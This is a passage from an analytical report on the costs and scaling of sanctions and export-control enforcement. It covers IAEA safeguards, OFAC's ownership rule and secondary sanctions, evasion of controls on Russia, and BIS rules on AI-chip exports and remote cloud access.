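A design's fixed costs may also rise as the market grows. In the earlier comparison, supervising the five gatekeepers cost $10 million a year, and the low elasticity depended on the market staying concentrated. If a tenfold increase in customers attracts ten times as many suppliers, supervision costs $100 million, and the total with 10,000 customers is $105 million instead of $15 million.

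The IAEA would probably run short of inspectors before it ran short of equipment. Visiting ten times as many sites at the same rate would take about 143,000 days in the field a year, compared with 14,302 in 2023. Voluntary contributions could pay for more cameras and satellite images, but the agency's policy is not to spend these contributions on inspectors' salaries, so the capped regular budget limits how many inspectors it can hire.

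A milder version of this test may be coming. By 2024, 31 countries had pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Findlay doubts they will succeed and expects the slow pace of construction to give the agency time to prepare. Among other ideas, he suggests that states planning new reactors pay in advance into a fund for the safeguards work they will create. The fund would grow with the number of newcomers, but the agency would have to change its salary policy before it could spend the money on inspectors.

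## What financial sanctions show

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people, companies and ships that Americans may not do business with. The yearly rate of new US financial sanctions has risen by more than 1,000% since the attacks of September 2001, according to the Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. OFAC has still stayed fairly small, because banks do most of the monitoring.

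### How a small office reaches millions of payments

OFAC's investigators gather evidence that someone belongs on the list, for example because he supplies a foreign army. Once OFAC publishes his name, American banks must freeze ("block") any money they hold for him and refuse his payments. They use software that compares customers and payments with the list. Dollar payments between two foreign companies usually pass through an American bank as well, so the list affects trade outside the United States. Adding a name costs OFAC the same whether banks handle a million payments a day or a billion.

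Banks are strictly liable, so OFAC can fine them even if they did not know they were dealing with a listed party. A bank therefore cannot avoid a fine by choosing not to check who it is dealing with. The fine can be up to twice the value of the transaction.

OFAC also leaves much of the supervision to other agencies. Agencies such as the Federal Reserve review a bank's sanctions screening when they examine its controls against money laundering, according to *Economic Sanctions*, a report by the Government Accountability Office. At the start of fiscal 2020, 55 of OFAC's 259 authorised posts were vacant, including six of its 14 posts for sanctions compliance officers.

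OFAC's budget was about $47 million in fiscal 2019, 58% more after inflation than five years earlier. More recent figures cover its parent, the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which also employs intelligence analysts. Congress gave the parent office 659 posts and $237.7 million for fiscal 2026, up from $175 million in fiscal 2021.

A cost elasticity is hard to calculate from these figures. GAO found that the Treasury, State and Commerce Departments all had trouble measuring how their sanctions workload changes over time. OFAC also decides how many parties to list, so a larger staff may be both a cause and a result of a longer list.

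The cost of a listing is easier to estimate, at least roughly. By January 2025, the State Department and the Treasury had listed over 6,000 people and entities in connection with Russia, according to GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025). By September 2024, the two departments had committed $90 million of extra Ukraine funding to sanctions and export controls against Russia, or about $15,000 per listed party. The full cost is higher because permanent staff also worked on the listings, although some of the $90 million paid for other things, such as new facilities.

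OFAC has since added names more slowly. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that it sanctioned over 1,300 people and entities in the first year of the second Trump administration, fewer than in any year from 2022 to 2024. Its fines vary widely by case. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) lists one of them, a $1 million penalty against FTI Consulting, among the events of June 2026.

Software may lower the cost per listing. OFAC is replacing an old case-management system that the Treasury says can no longer keep pace. The U.S. Treasury's *FY 2027 Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses Summary of Capital Investments* puts OFAC's main technology spending at $3.9 million in fiscal 2025 and an estimated $9.8 million in 2026. That is little money for a list that every American bank relies on, and any mistake in the list reaches all of them. The Treasury reports that it released 99%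 of listings on time and without errors in fiscal 2025.

### The ownership rule

A listed businessman could avoid all this by acting through a company that he owns. OFAC therefore applies an ownership rule, which extends the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50% or more. A bank can apply it in four steps:

1. Find out who owns the company and how much each owner holds.
2. Mark every owner who is on the list, or who falls under the restrictions because of its own owners.
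3. Add up the marked owners' shares. If they come to 50% or more, treat the company as if it were on the list.
4. Repeat the calculation for any company that this one partly owns.

For example, suppose two people on a sanctions list own 30% and 20% of a shipping company. Their stakes add up to 50%, so banks must block the company's money, even if the two have never met. If the shipping company owns half of a port operator, banks must block the port operator's money too, although the two people's combined indirect stake in it is only 25%. If one of them genuinely sells one percentage point of the shipping company to a buyer who isn't on the list, their total falls to 49% and the rule no longer covers either company.

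OFAC has added owners' shares together since 2014, when its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* replaced the 2008 version. Under that version, neither owner in the example would have triggered the rule, because neither holds half of the company alone.

The ownership rule saves OFAC a lot of work. If each of the 6,000 parties listed over Russia owned three companies, listing those companies separately would add 18,000 listings and cost $270 million at $15,000 each. OFAC would also need another listing whenever an owner registered a new company. Under the rule, the restrictions cover a new subsidiary from its first day.

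Banks and trading companies pay to identify these subsidiaries, because their names may not appear on any list. When the 2014 guidance appeared, JD Supra pointed out that adding up the shares would make screening more burdensome. If it costs $500 to find out who owns a company, 30 banks investigating the same one spend $15,000 between them, as much as a listing costs in the estimate above. Banks also have to check companies that turn out to have no listed owners, so if one company in 1,000 falls under the rule, they spend an average of $500,000 to find each one. The additional cost is lower where a bank already collects ownership records to comply with money-laundering laws.

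With a fixed percentage, evaders also know exactly how much ownership they have to give up. A listed owner can transfer shares to a relative and keep running the company. OFAC has tried to address this in guidance on sham transactions. The law firm Davis Polk connects that guidance to several enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025, in which OFAC treated an American trust as blocked because a listed person could direct it, even though he did not own half of it. Davis Polk sees a tension between this approach and the ownership rule. A control test catches more evaders, but control is much harder for a bank to check than a shareholding. Thompson Hine reported that the Commerce Department adopted its own 50% rule for export controls, then suspended it for a year from November 2025.

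### Threatening foreign banks

OFAC's ordinary sanctions apply to Americans and to payments that pass through the United States. They do not stop a Turkish bank from paying a Chinese supplier in yuan on behalf of a Russian factory. Under secondary sanctions, which fill this gap, a foreign bank that serves certain listed parties may lose its accounts at American banks, and with them its access to the dollar.

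President Biden issued such a threat on 22 December 2023. Orrick's *U.S. Authorizes Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions That Support Russia’s Military-Industrial Base* (2024) explains that the order covers foreign banks that support Russia's military industry, even unknowingly. At first, the threat applied to dealings with about 1,200 listed people and entities. Koning (2024), who blogs about money, notes that foreign banks could still serve other Russians under US sanctions. In June 2024, OFAC extended the threat to everyone listed under its main Russia programme.

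Under the deterrence condition, a bank would refuse Russian customers if its expected loss from punishment exceeded what it earns from them. A bank that earns $2 million a year from Russian trade and would lose $100 million without the dollar does best to refuse them if the risk of punishment is above 2%. A regional bank that earns the same amount from Russian trade but only $1 million from dollar business would keep its Russian customers even if punishment were certain. Making the threat costs the Treasury no more with 10,000 foreign banks than with 100.

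The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia responded by delaying or refusing payments linked to Russia. China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April 2024, and trade between the two countries fell sharply, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*. But in May, more Russian companies began arranging payments through smaller Chinese banks, and trade started to recover in the second half of the year. This fits the calculation, since small banks often have less dollar business to lose.

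Turkish exports to Russia were still falling in June 2024, as Koning showed. Later that year, bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working* reported that imports had become more expensive and slower to arrive, but trade volume had not changed much. It argued that these costs added to inflation, which led the Russian central bank to raise its main interest rate to 21% in October.

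The order therefore seems to have made trade with Russia more expensive without reducing it much for long. The evidence is weak because it is mostly press reports and trade totals, and the totals also depend on the exchange rate and on what Russians can afford. A threat also has to remain believable. Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* quoted the view that the true test would be whether OFAC punished a foreign bank under the expanded powers, which it had not yet done.

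Academic studies of other sanctions on Russia provide stronger evidence that financial restrictions and threats have an effect. In *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024) examined individual bank accounts in the eurozone's system for large payments and found that the European Union's 2014 and 2022 sanctions on Russian banks had sizable effects. The EU had sanctioned these banks directly, so the result does not show how well a threat works on banks in third countries.

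*Risk of Sanctions* looks at threats against trade in goods rather than against banks. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments introduced most of their restrictions on Russian imports at once and promised more if the war continued. Using detailed customs records, the paper compares products sanctioned at different times. Trade in many of them fell months before the sanctions applied. Trade also fell in a wide range of products that governments never sanctioned but that traders could have expected them to sanction. Governments therefore got part of the effect before they had a rule to enforce.

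### How controlled goods kept reaching Russia

Western governments drew up a common list of 50 categories of products, such as certain electronics, that Russia needs for its weapons. GAO added up reported exports of these products to Russia from 51 countries and Hong Kong, adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Exports to Russia | Change from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $12.2 billion | |
| 2022 | $7.3 billion | –40% |
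| 2023 | $8.2 billion | –33% |

The small recovery in 2023 came from the less sensitive half of the list. Exports of the products that worried governments most continued to fall.

The Commerce Department estimated that Russia paid, on average, more than twice as much for microelectronics as before the invasion. If prices doubled, a one-third fall in spending would mean that Russia received a third of the earlier quantity. Applying that calculation to the whole list would exaggerate the fall, because the list contains much more than microelectronics. GAO's totals also come from the exporting countries' records, which may leave out what a middleman adds to the price after the goods leave the factory. Commerce estimated a gap of $5 billion between the critical items that Russia probably wanted to import in 2023 and those it obtained.

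Much of the trade moved to countries that had not joined the sanctions. The US Commerce Department looked at all products subject to US export controls and found that, in July 2023, shipments to Russia from the European Union and East Asia were still below their earlier level. Shipments from China, Hong Kong and India dipped after the invasion but had recovered by early 2023. Central Asian countries exported far more to Russia than before, which the department considered a possible sign of evasion.

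After the invasion, China accounted for nearly 80% of exports to Russia of products on the common list. By January 2024, according to the State Department, Chinese middlemen had supplied Russia with over $2.3 billion of these products made by companies from the United States and its partners. Manufacturers do not have to know every later buyer of their products, and banks see the payment but not the chip being bought, so neither can easily recognise a forbidden sale made through a middleman.

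Something similar happened with oil. In December 2022, Western governments allowed their shipping and insurance companies to handle Russian crude oil only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. These companies dominated the market, which made them a good control point. Russia then began using a "shadow fleet" of tankers with hidden owners and unreliable or fraudulent insurance. The share of Russian crude exports that the price cap covered fell from 83% in October 2022 to about 30% in December 2023. The new fleet was expensive, and US officials believe later sanctions on ships raised Russia's transport costs further. But once Russia had paid for substitutes, it had a way to ship oil without the Western companies.

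### Why evaders can replace a company faster than officials can list it

Some experts told GAO that when the government sanctions a company for evading export controls, others take its place. How quickly this happens is difficult to measure because officials know only about the replacements they have found. But replacing a company clearly takes less work than sanctioning it, because the evader only has to fill in a registration form, whereas the government has to identify the company, collect evidence that would survive a legal challenge and get several departments to agree.

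Suppose a listing costs the government $15,000, registering a new shell company costs the evader $2,000, and the evader earns $50,000 a month. Registration costs less than a seventh as much as the listing. The evader's main loss is the profit he gives up while he opens a new bank account and finds suppliers willing to deal with an unknown company.

| Time until the evader is back in business | Evader's loss | Government spending per dollar of loss |
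|---|---|---|
| One week | about $14,000 | $1.10 |
| One month | $52,000 | $0.29 |
| Six months | $302,000 | $0.05 |

Strict checks by banks and company registries can therefore do more to change the ratio than a cheaper listing process. Faster listing also helps, because if officials take six months to list the company, the evader has already earned $300,000 and a month's interruption will not deter him.

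The government can also choose targets that are hard to replace. OFAC listed over 450 entities and vessels in Iran's oil trade in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss. The owner of a listed tanker can rename it or move it to a new company, but buying another tanker costs far more than registering a shell company. The professionals who set up offshore structures are another such target. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023), which simulates attacks on the offshore networks of Russian oligarchs, concludes that governments should consider sanctioning these professionals instead of, or in addition to, the oligarchs. If one adviser manages 50 companies, a single $15,000 listing costs $300 per company. The proposal still has to be tested against real data, as the paper acknowledges, and another adviser might take over the clients.

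Evaders also have the advantage of continuing income, while the government's extra money was temporary. The State Department used its Ukraine funding to pay 78 contractors who researched targets and analysed data on Russia sanctions. That funding was due to expire in September 2025. Officials told GAO that they would have to cut back significantly without more money, but had made no contingency plan. The department's chief economist had already stopped analysing Russian sanctions evasion in May for lack of staff.

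### Costs for banks, customers and charities

The Treasury's budget does not include what banks spend on screening. If 5,000 banks each spent $100,000 a year, the total would be $500 million, about twice the budget of OFAC's parent office. Each bank has to buy software and investigate possible matches, including customers who merely share a name with someone on the sanctions list. Most of this cost grows with the number of customers and payments, even if the list stays the same length.

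Overcompliance, where a bank refuses more business than the law requires, harms customers too. For example, a bank might earn $5,000 a year from the account of a charity that sends medicine to a country under sanctions, but have to spend $20,000 checking the charity's payments. The bank would probably close the account, even if it is sure that the charity is honest. Closing all accounts linked to a region is even cheaper, because the bank no longer has to examine any of them.

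Governments try to prevent this with exceptions. The United States, for example, permits sales of food and medicine to Iran. But an exception does not make the account profitable. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) reports that such exceptions often fail because companies overcomply, and that companies regularly keep restrictions after a government has lifted the sanctions. This may now affect Syria. President Trump removed US sanctions on the country from July 2025, according to National Law Review, but a bank that closed its Syrian accounts will reopen them only if it decides that doing so is worth the trouble.

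Overcompliance can look like a success to the sanctioning government. Trade that was never under sanctions also fell, which put additional pressure on Russia's economy at no cost to enforcement agencies. For a government that wants to stop a few dangerous products and leave other trade alone, overcompliance is a harmful mistake.

Banks also send the government suspicious-activity reports about payments that may involve a crime. They risk a penalty for missing a criminal, so they have reason to report when in doubt. If banks filed four million reports a year and each took ten minutes to read, the government would need over 400 full-time analysts to read them all. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) instead searches the data for patterns, such as signs of Russian sanctions evasion, and alerts banks to them. A report that nobody reads on arrival can still help an investigator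 who later searches for a name. But it does not stop the payment it describes, and it takes the bank as long to write as one that is read immediately.

### Do sanctions work despite the leaks?

Supporters can point to large effects for little public money. By September 2024, US agencies had committed about $164 million in extra funding to sanctions and export controls against Russia. The United States and its partners froze $280 billion of Russian reserves, and Russia has had to pay more for worse components. State Department officials say Russia relies on decades-old equipment from storage and lower-quality munitions from Iran and North Korea. These agencies are judging their own work, but nearly all of the 11 outside experts GAO interviewed also thought the export controls had achieved some success.

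The effect on the whole economy is less clear. GAO estimated how Russia's economy would have grown without the events of 2022 by combining data from countries that had resembled it beforehand, including Poland, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Russia's actual growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than this estimate, but GAO found no statistically significant difference in 2023 or 2024. The method cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the war, which pushed up output. Russia's military spending rose from 3.6% of its economy in 2021 to an estimated 7.1% in 2024, and military production adds to output without making people better off.

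Sceptics reply that Russia has continued to fight. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Russia* reports doubts that sanctions can change Russian behaviour while large economies such as China, India, Turkey and Brazil do not join them. Higher prices may also matter less than they seem to. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $20,000 worth of foreign chips, doubling the price of the chips makes the missile only 2% more expensive. A chip shortage would do more damage than the higher price.

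The threat to foreign banks may also weaken with use. Russia has developed other ways to make payments with China, and banks that learn to do without the dollar no longer have reason to fear the Treasury. Changes in policy also weaken the threat, because a company that expects relief within months has more reason to wait than to give up its business. The United States sanctioned the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, then offered the Russian oil sector significant relief in March 2026.

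GAO's main criticism was that the agencies had never set measurable targets, so they could not tell how far they had succeeded. A one-third fall in exports of controlled products is valuable if the aim is to slow Russia's weapons production, because every missing component helps a little. But if the aim were to prevent harm that a single shipment could cause, $8.2 billion of exports in a year would mean the controls had failed.

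## What export controls on AI chips show

A bank can stop a payment when it recognises a listed party, but a chip maker often loses track of its chips once a distributor has resold them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, therefore still has officials carry out end-use checks. In these checks, an official visits or questions a buyer to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and that the buyer is using it as declared.

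### Eleven officers and 1,840 checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment, to find out whether a buyer was reliable. Officers posted at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. A member of Congress counted 11 such officers in early 2026, or roughly 147 checks per officer a year. At that rate, each officer would complete about three checks every five working days, including time spent traveling between countries.

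The number of shipments is far larger. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compares post-shipment checks with all exports to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
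| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

Most of these exports are harmless, and BIS analysts search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deliveries to check. A rack of advanced chips is therefore much more likely to receive a visit than the table suggests. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of checks doubled while exports grew by 14%. The number of checks probably depends more on priorities and access than on the volume of trade, so we can't estimate a cost elasticity from the table.

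The cost of visits, however, grows in proportion to their number. If posting an officer abroad costs $600,000 a year and each officer makes 147 checks a year, each check costs about $4,100. At that rate, checking just 1% of the 2024 exports to China and Hong Kong would take about 120 officers and $73 million a year. The whole enforcement arm of BIS had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

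The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown, though not on that scale. GAO found that its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and that funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put defence-related activities, which include end-use checks and licence reviews, at $239 million, about twice the 2024 figure.

### Checks that nobody finished

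The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found a problem that more officers would not have solved. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in BIS's case-management system. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the analyst responsible had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this if the result is favourable and five if it is not. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

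The delay weakened enforcement. In 13 cases, BIS had not put buyers with unsatisfactory results on its internal watch list, so they could apply for more American goods without extra scrutiny. In five cases, analysts had not opened the preliminary investigation that the guidance requires. The software could not flag overdue cases, so supervisors had to open the records one by one, and BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations and took action on the 13 buyers. Since 15% of its checks were left open, BIS could have improved enforcement more cheaply by adding an automatic reminder than by posting another officer abroad.

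### What violators stand to lose

BIS investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025. The cases include firearms smuggled to Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and toxins sent to China, so the same investigators must divide their time between chip smuggling and many other crimes. BIS also issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232.

Fines and other penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while indictments rose only from 112 to 162. A few large cases account for most of the difference. BIS collected $108 million in civil penalties from 53 cases in fiscal 2025, and $95 million of that came from Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip design tools to Chinese companies on the Entity List. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million,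 the highest fine the law allowed, over exports of chipmaking equipment.

David Peters, the enforcement chief, pointed out that his $87 million budget had produced $192 million in penalties, in addition to forfeitures. That is a good return for the Treasury, but it does not show how many violations enforcement prevented.

The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A company that makes $3 million on an illegal $10 million sale risks a fine of $20 million, so the chance of punishment has to exceed 15% to deter it. If the maximum were four times the value, the chance would have to exceed 7.5%. Neither fine would deter a shell company that has no money to pay it. Jail time can deter people regardless of their wealth, and courts imposed a total of 2,668 months in prison in the 2025 cases, but this may do little to deter smugglers who stay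 beyond the reach of American courts.

### From naming companies to naming owners

How much the Entity List restricts a company depends on how freely the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences to supply it. BIS reports that it approved over 2,100 such licences under the Biden administration, most of them to supply Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

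BIS added 142 names to the list in 2025. For most of the list's history, listing a company did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS has tried two ways of covering companies it has not named. One is to list addresses, as it did in June 2024 with eight in Hong Kong that shell companies had used. Exporters need a licence to supply any company at those addresses, including innocent ones. A smuggler can't avoid this requirement by registering a new company at a listed address, but he can by using a different address.

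The second was the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, a 50% ownership rule for foreign companies, much like OFAC's. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that a company owned by several listed parties is subject to the strictest restrictions on any of them, even if that party holds a smaller stake. It adds that an exporter that knows a company has a listed shareholder, but not the size of the stake, has to find out or apply for a licence. Exporters would therefore have to research ownership themselves, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) points out.

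The rule required very little work from BIS because it covered subsidiaries without new listings. Yet it applied for only six weeks. At a summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it, and China agreed to suspend restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. When the two governments extended their truce by two months, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will take effect again after that date unless BIS extends the suspension again.

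The breadth that makes a rule easy to administer can also cause diplomatic trouble, because a rule that affects thousands of companies at once gives the other government cause to respond on a similar scale. Officials who list companies one at a time can choose which disputes to have.

But naming companies can also strain diplomatic relations. BIS added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and late November 2026. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* carries a Reuters report that the administration had held back from listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid tension with Beijing. The pause, which affected both the old method of adding companies and the new one, was not due to a shortage of staff.

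Exporters that prepare for the suspended rule's return pay for screening that does not yet stop any sale. Crowell & Moring advised exporters in November to update their ownership checks and contracts during the suspension, because BIS could bring the rule back without further notice.

### Smuggling cases and estimates

Prosecutors have uncovered some large schemes. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, investigators broke up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. A March 2026 indictment accuses three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They have not been convicted. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according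 to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

Nobody knows what share of the smuggling these cases represent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, Operation Gatekeeper involved about 4,000 chips, or 3% of the median estimate, and the Super Micro case involved about 62,500, or 45%. These percentages are rough because neither scheme was confined to 2024.

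About 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips can complete a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, according to Shavit's figures. If the controls were meant to prevent even one such run, even the lowest estimate, 10,000 smuggled chips, would be too many, provided the chips were about as fast as H100s and one actor held them all.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how long enforcement can take even when the authority knows whom to investigate. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US authorities suspect some of this hardware went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Commerce and Justice Departments announced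 no charges when they published their account of the investigation in November 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials visit Megaspeed; Nvidia puts it on its "no sell" list |
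| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List |

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government restricted the company. A supplier can refuse a customer without gathering evidence for a listing or consulting other departments. But Nvidia had supplied billions of dollars' worth of hardware before it stopped, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether it had known its client. A buyer refused by one supplier can also turn to resellers, all of which a listing would bind.

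The listing followed weeks of press reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Senator Pete Ricketts, who had proposed a bill that would force a decision within 30 days, said the department still had to explain the delay, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the department's handling of the case. Some of the delay may have been justified, since an early listing can warn a suspect while prosecutors are collecting evidence. The departments have not said whether this was the reason.

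BIS had to name all seven companies separately: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force and Swiftdata owned at least half of Megaspeed, listing Swiftdata would have covered Megaspeed and its majority-owned subsidiaries, and BIS would have needed to list only Swiftdata and Apex.

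Apex would have needed its own listing even under an ownership rule, because such a rule does not count loans. Apex had lent money to one of the Malaysian subsidiaries, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted any chips and that it will challenge the listing.

The reach of Megaspeed's listing is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The omission matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever they were made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

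### Renting chips instead of buying them

US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but a data centre in Malaysia could apparently buy them and sell a Chinese company computing time over the internet. A company that could rent chips this way did not need to smuggle them. An interim final rule on this remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Such a rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

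The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit into a number of chips.

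| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

BIS adds up the computing power that all covered customers receive from a data centre. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s there, the centre is over the limit. Sites that pool their resources count as one, even if they are in different countries.

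By Shavit's figures, 758 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. A customer just below the limit could therefore train a model large enough to count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act in about five months, but would need more than five years for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The limit is much better at preventing the largest training runs than at preventing the use of finished models, which takes far fewer chips. Because BIS defined the limit in computing power instead of chips, faster chips don't increase the total computing power a customer can buy under it, but better algorithms let the customer do more with that computing power.

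### Who has to know the customer

Under the rule, suppliers should obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must establish whether covered parties directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to have known of a violation unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

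According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier also has to consider whether a customer from an unrestricted country is training a model for a Chinese company or providing one to it. The supplier may be three or four contracts away from the company it is supposed to identify.

A data centre also needs a licence if it begins to serve covered customers above the limit with chips it already owns, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

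The rule also requires licences based on the chips' destination. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier reports its shipments every month. They also need one for the United Arab Emirates, unless the deal involves only certain preapproved companies.

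BIS had already placed similar duties on private firms in January 2026, when it set conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China itself. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory's work grows with the number of shipments, but BIS does not have to hire anyone to do it.

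### Where the costs go

Suppose 20 suppliers sell advanced chips to 300 foreign data centres, and each centre buys from three suppliers and has 200 corporate customers. The table shows what the checks might cost a year, both in this case and if each centre had ten times as many customers.

| Task | 60,000 customers | 600,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| BIS supervises 20 suppliers at $500,000 each | $10m | $10m |
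| Suppliers review 900 sets of records at $5,000 each | $4.5m | $4.5m |
| Data centres check customers at $500 each | $30m | $300m |
| Total | $44.5m | $314.5m |

BIS's cost does not rise with the number of customers, but the total cost does, with an elasticity of about 0.85. Data centres, most of them foreign, bear nearly all of the increase and will pass it on to customers who have nothing to do with China. Three suppliers also review the same centre's records separately. A shared register of audited data centres would remove two of those reviews.

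BIS cannot hand over all the work, because it has to decide on licence applications itself. It handled about 30,500 in 2025, taking 62 days on average. If the new requirements add 5,000 a year, its caseload will rise by 16%. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that licensing had already slowed amid staff turnover and a government shutdown. Someone also has to read the monthly reports from suppliers.

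The checks are unlikely to be as good as the table assumes. A data centre that wants more chips has reason to report that none of its customers is Chinese-owned, just as the auditors in Gujarat had reason to report clean air. The supplier wants the sale too, so both may accept complete paperwork without checking that it is true. BIS could repeat some of the checks on a random sample of customers, but few of its officers are posted abroad, and they already have 147 visits a year to make.

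BIS has strong leverage over a data centre that is still growing, because the centre will need new chips within a year or two. The threat of cutting off supplies gives BIS little leverage over a centre that has all the chips it wants, which is in the same position as the regional bank with little dollar business. The rule does not cover computing power from data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports.

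### Objections to the rule's legal basis

BIS used to tell companies that computing services were not subject to its regulations, because a provider that rents out computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill. Critics can therefore argue that BIS knew it lacked this power, asked Congress for it, and used it before Congress had granted it.

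BIS can defend the rule as a control on hardware. A chip licence has always depended on what the buyer will do with the chip, and serving a Chinese company is one such use. This argument is strongest for new shipments. It is weaker for a foreign data centre that bought its chips lawfully and has not moved them since, because BIS has to treat a change of customers as a transfer of the chips. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition requires existing centres to apply for a licence within 90 days.

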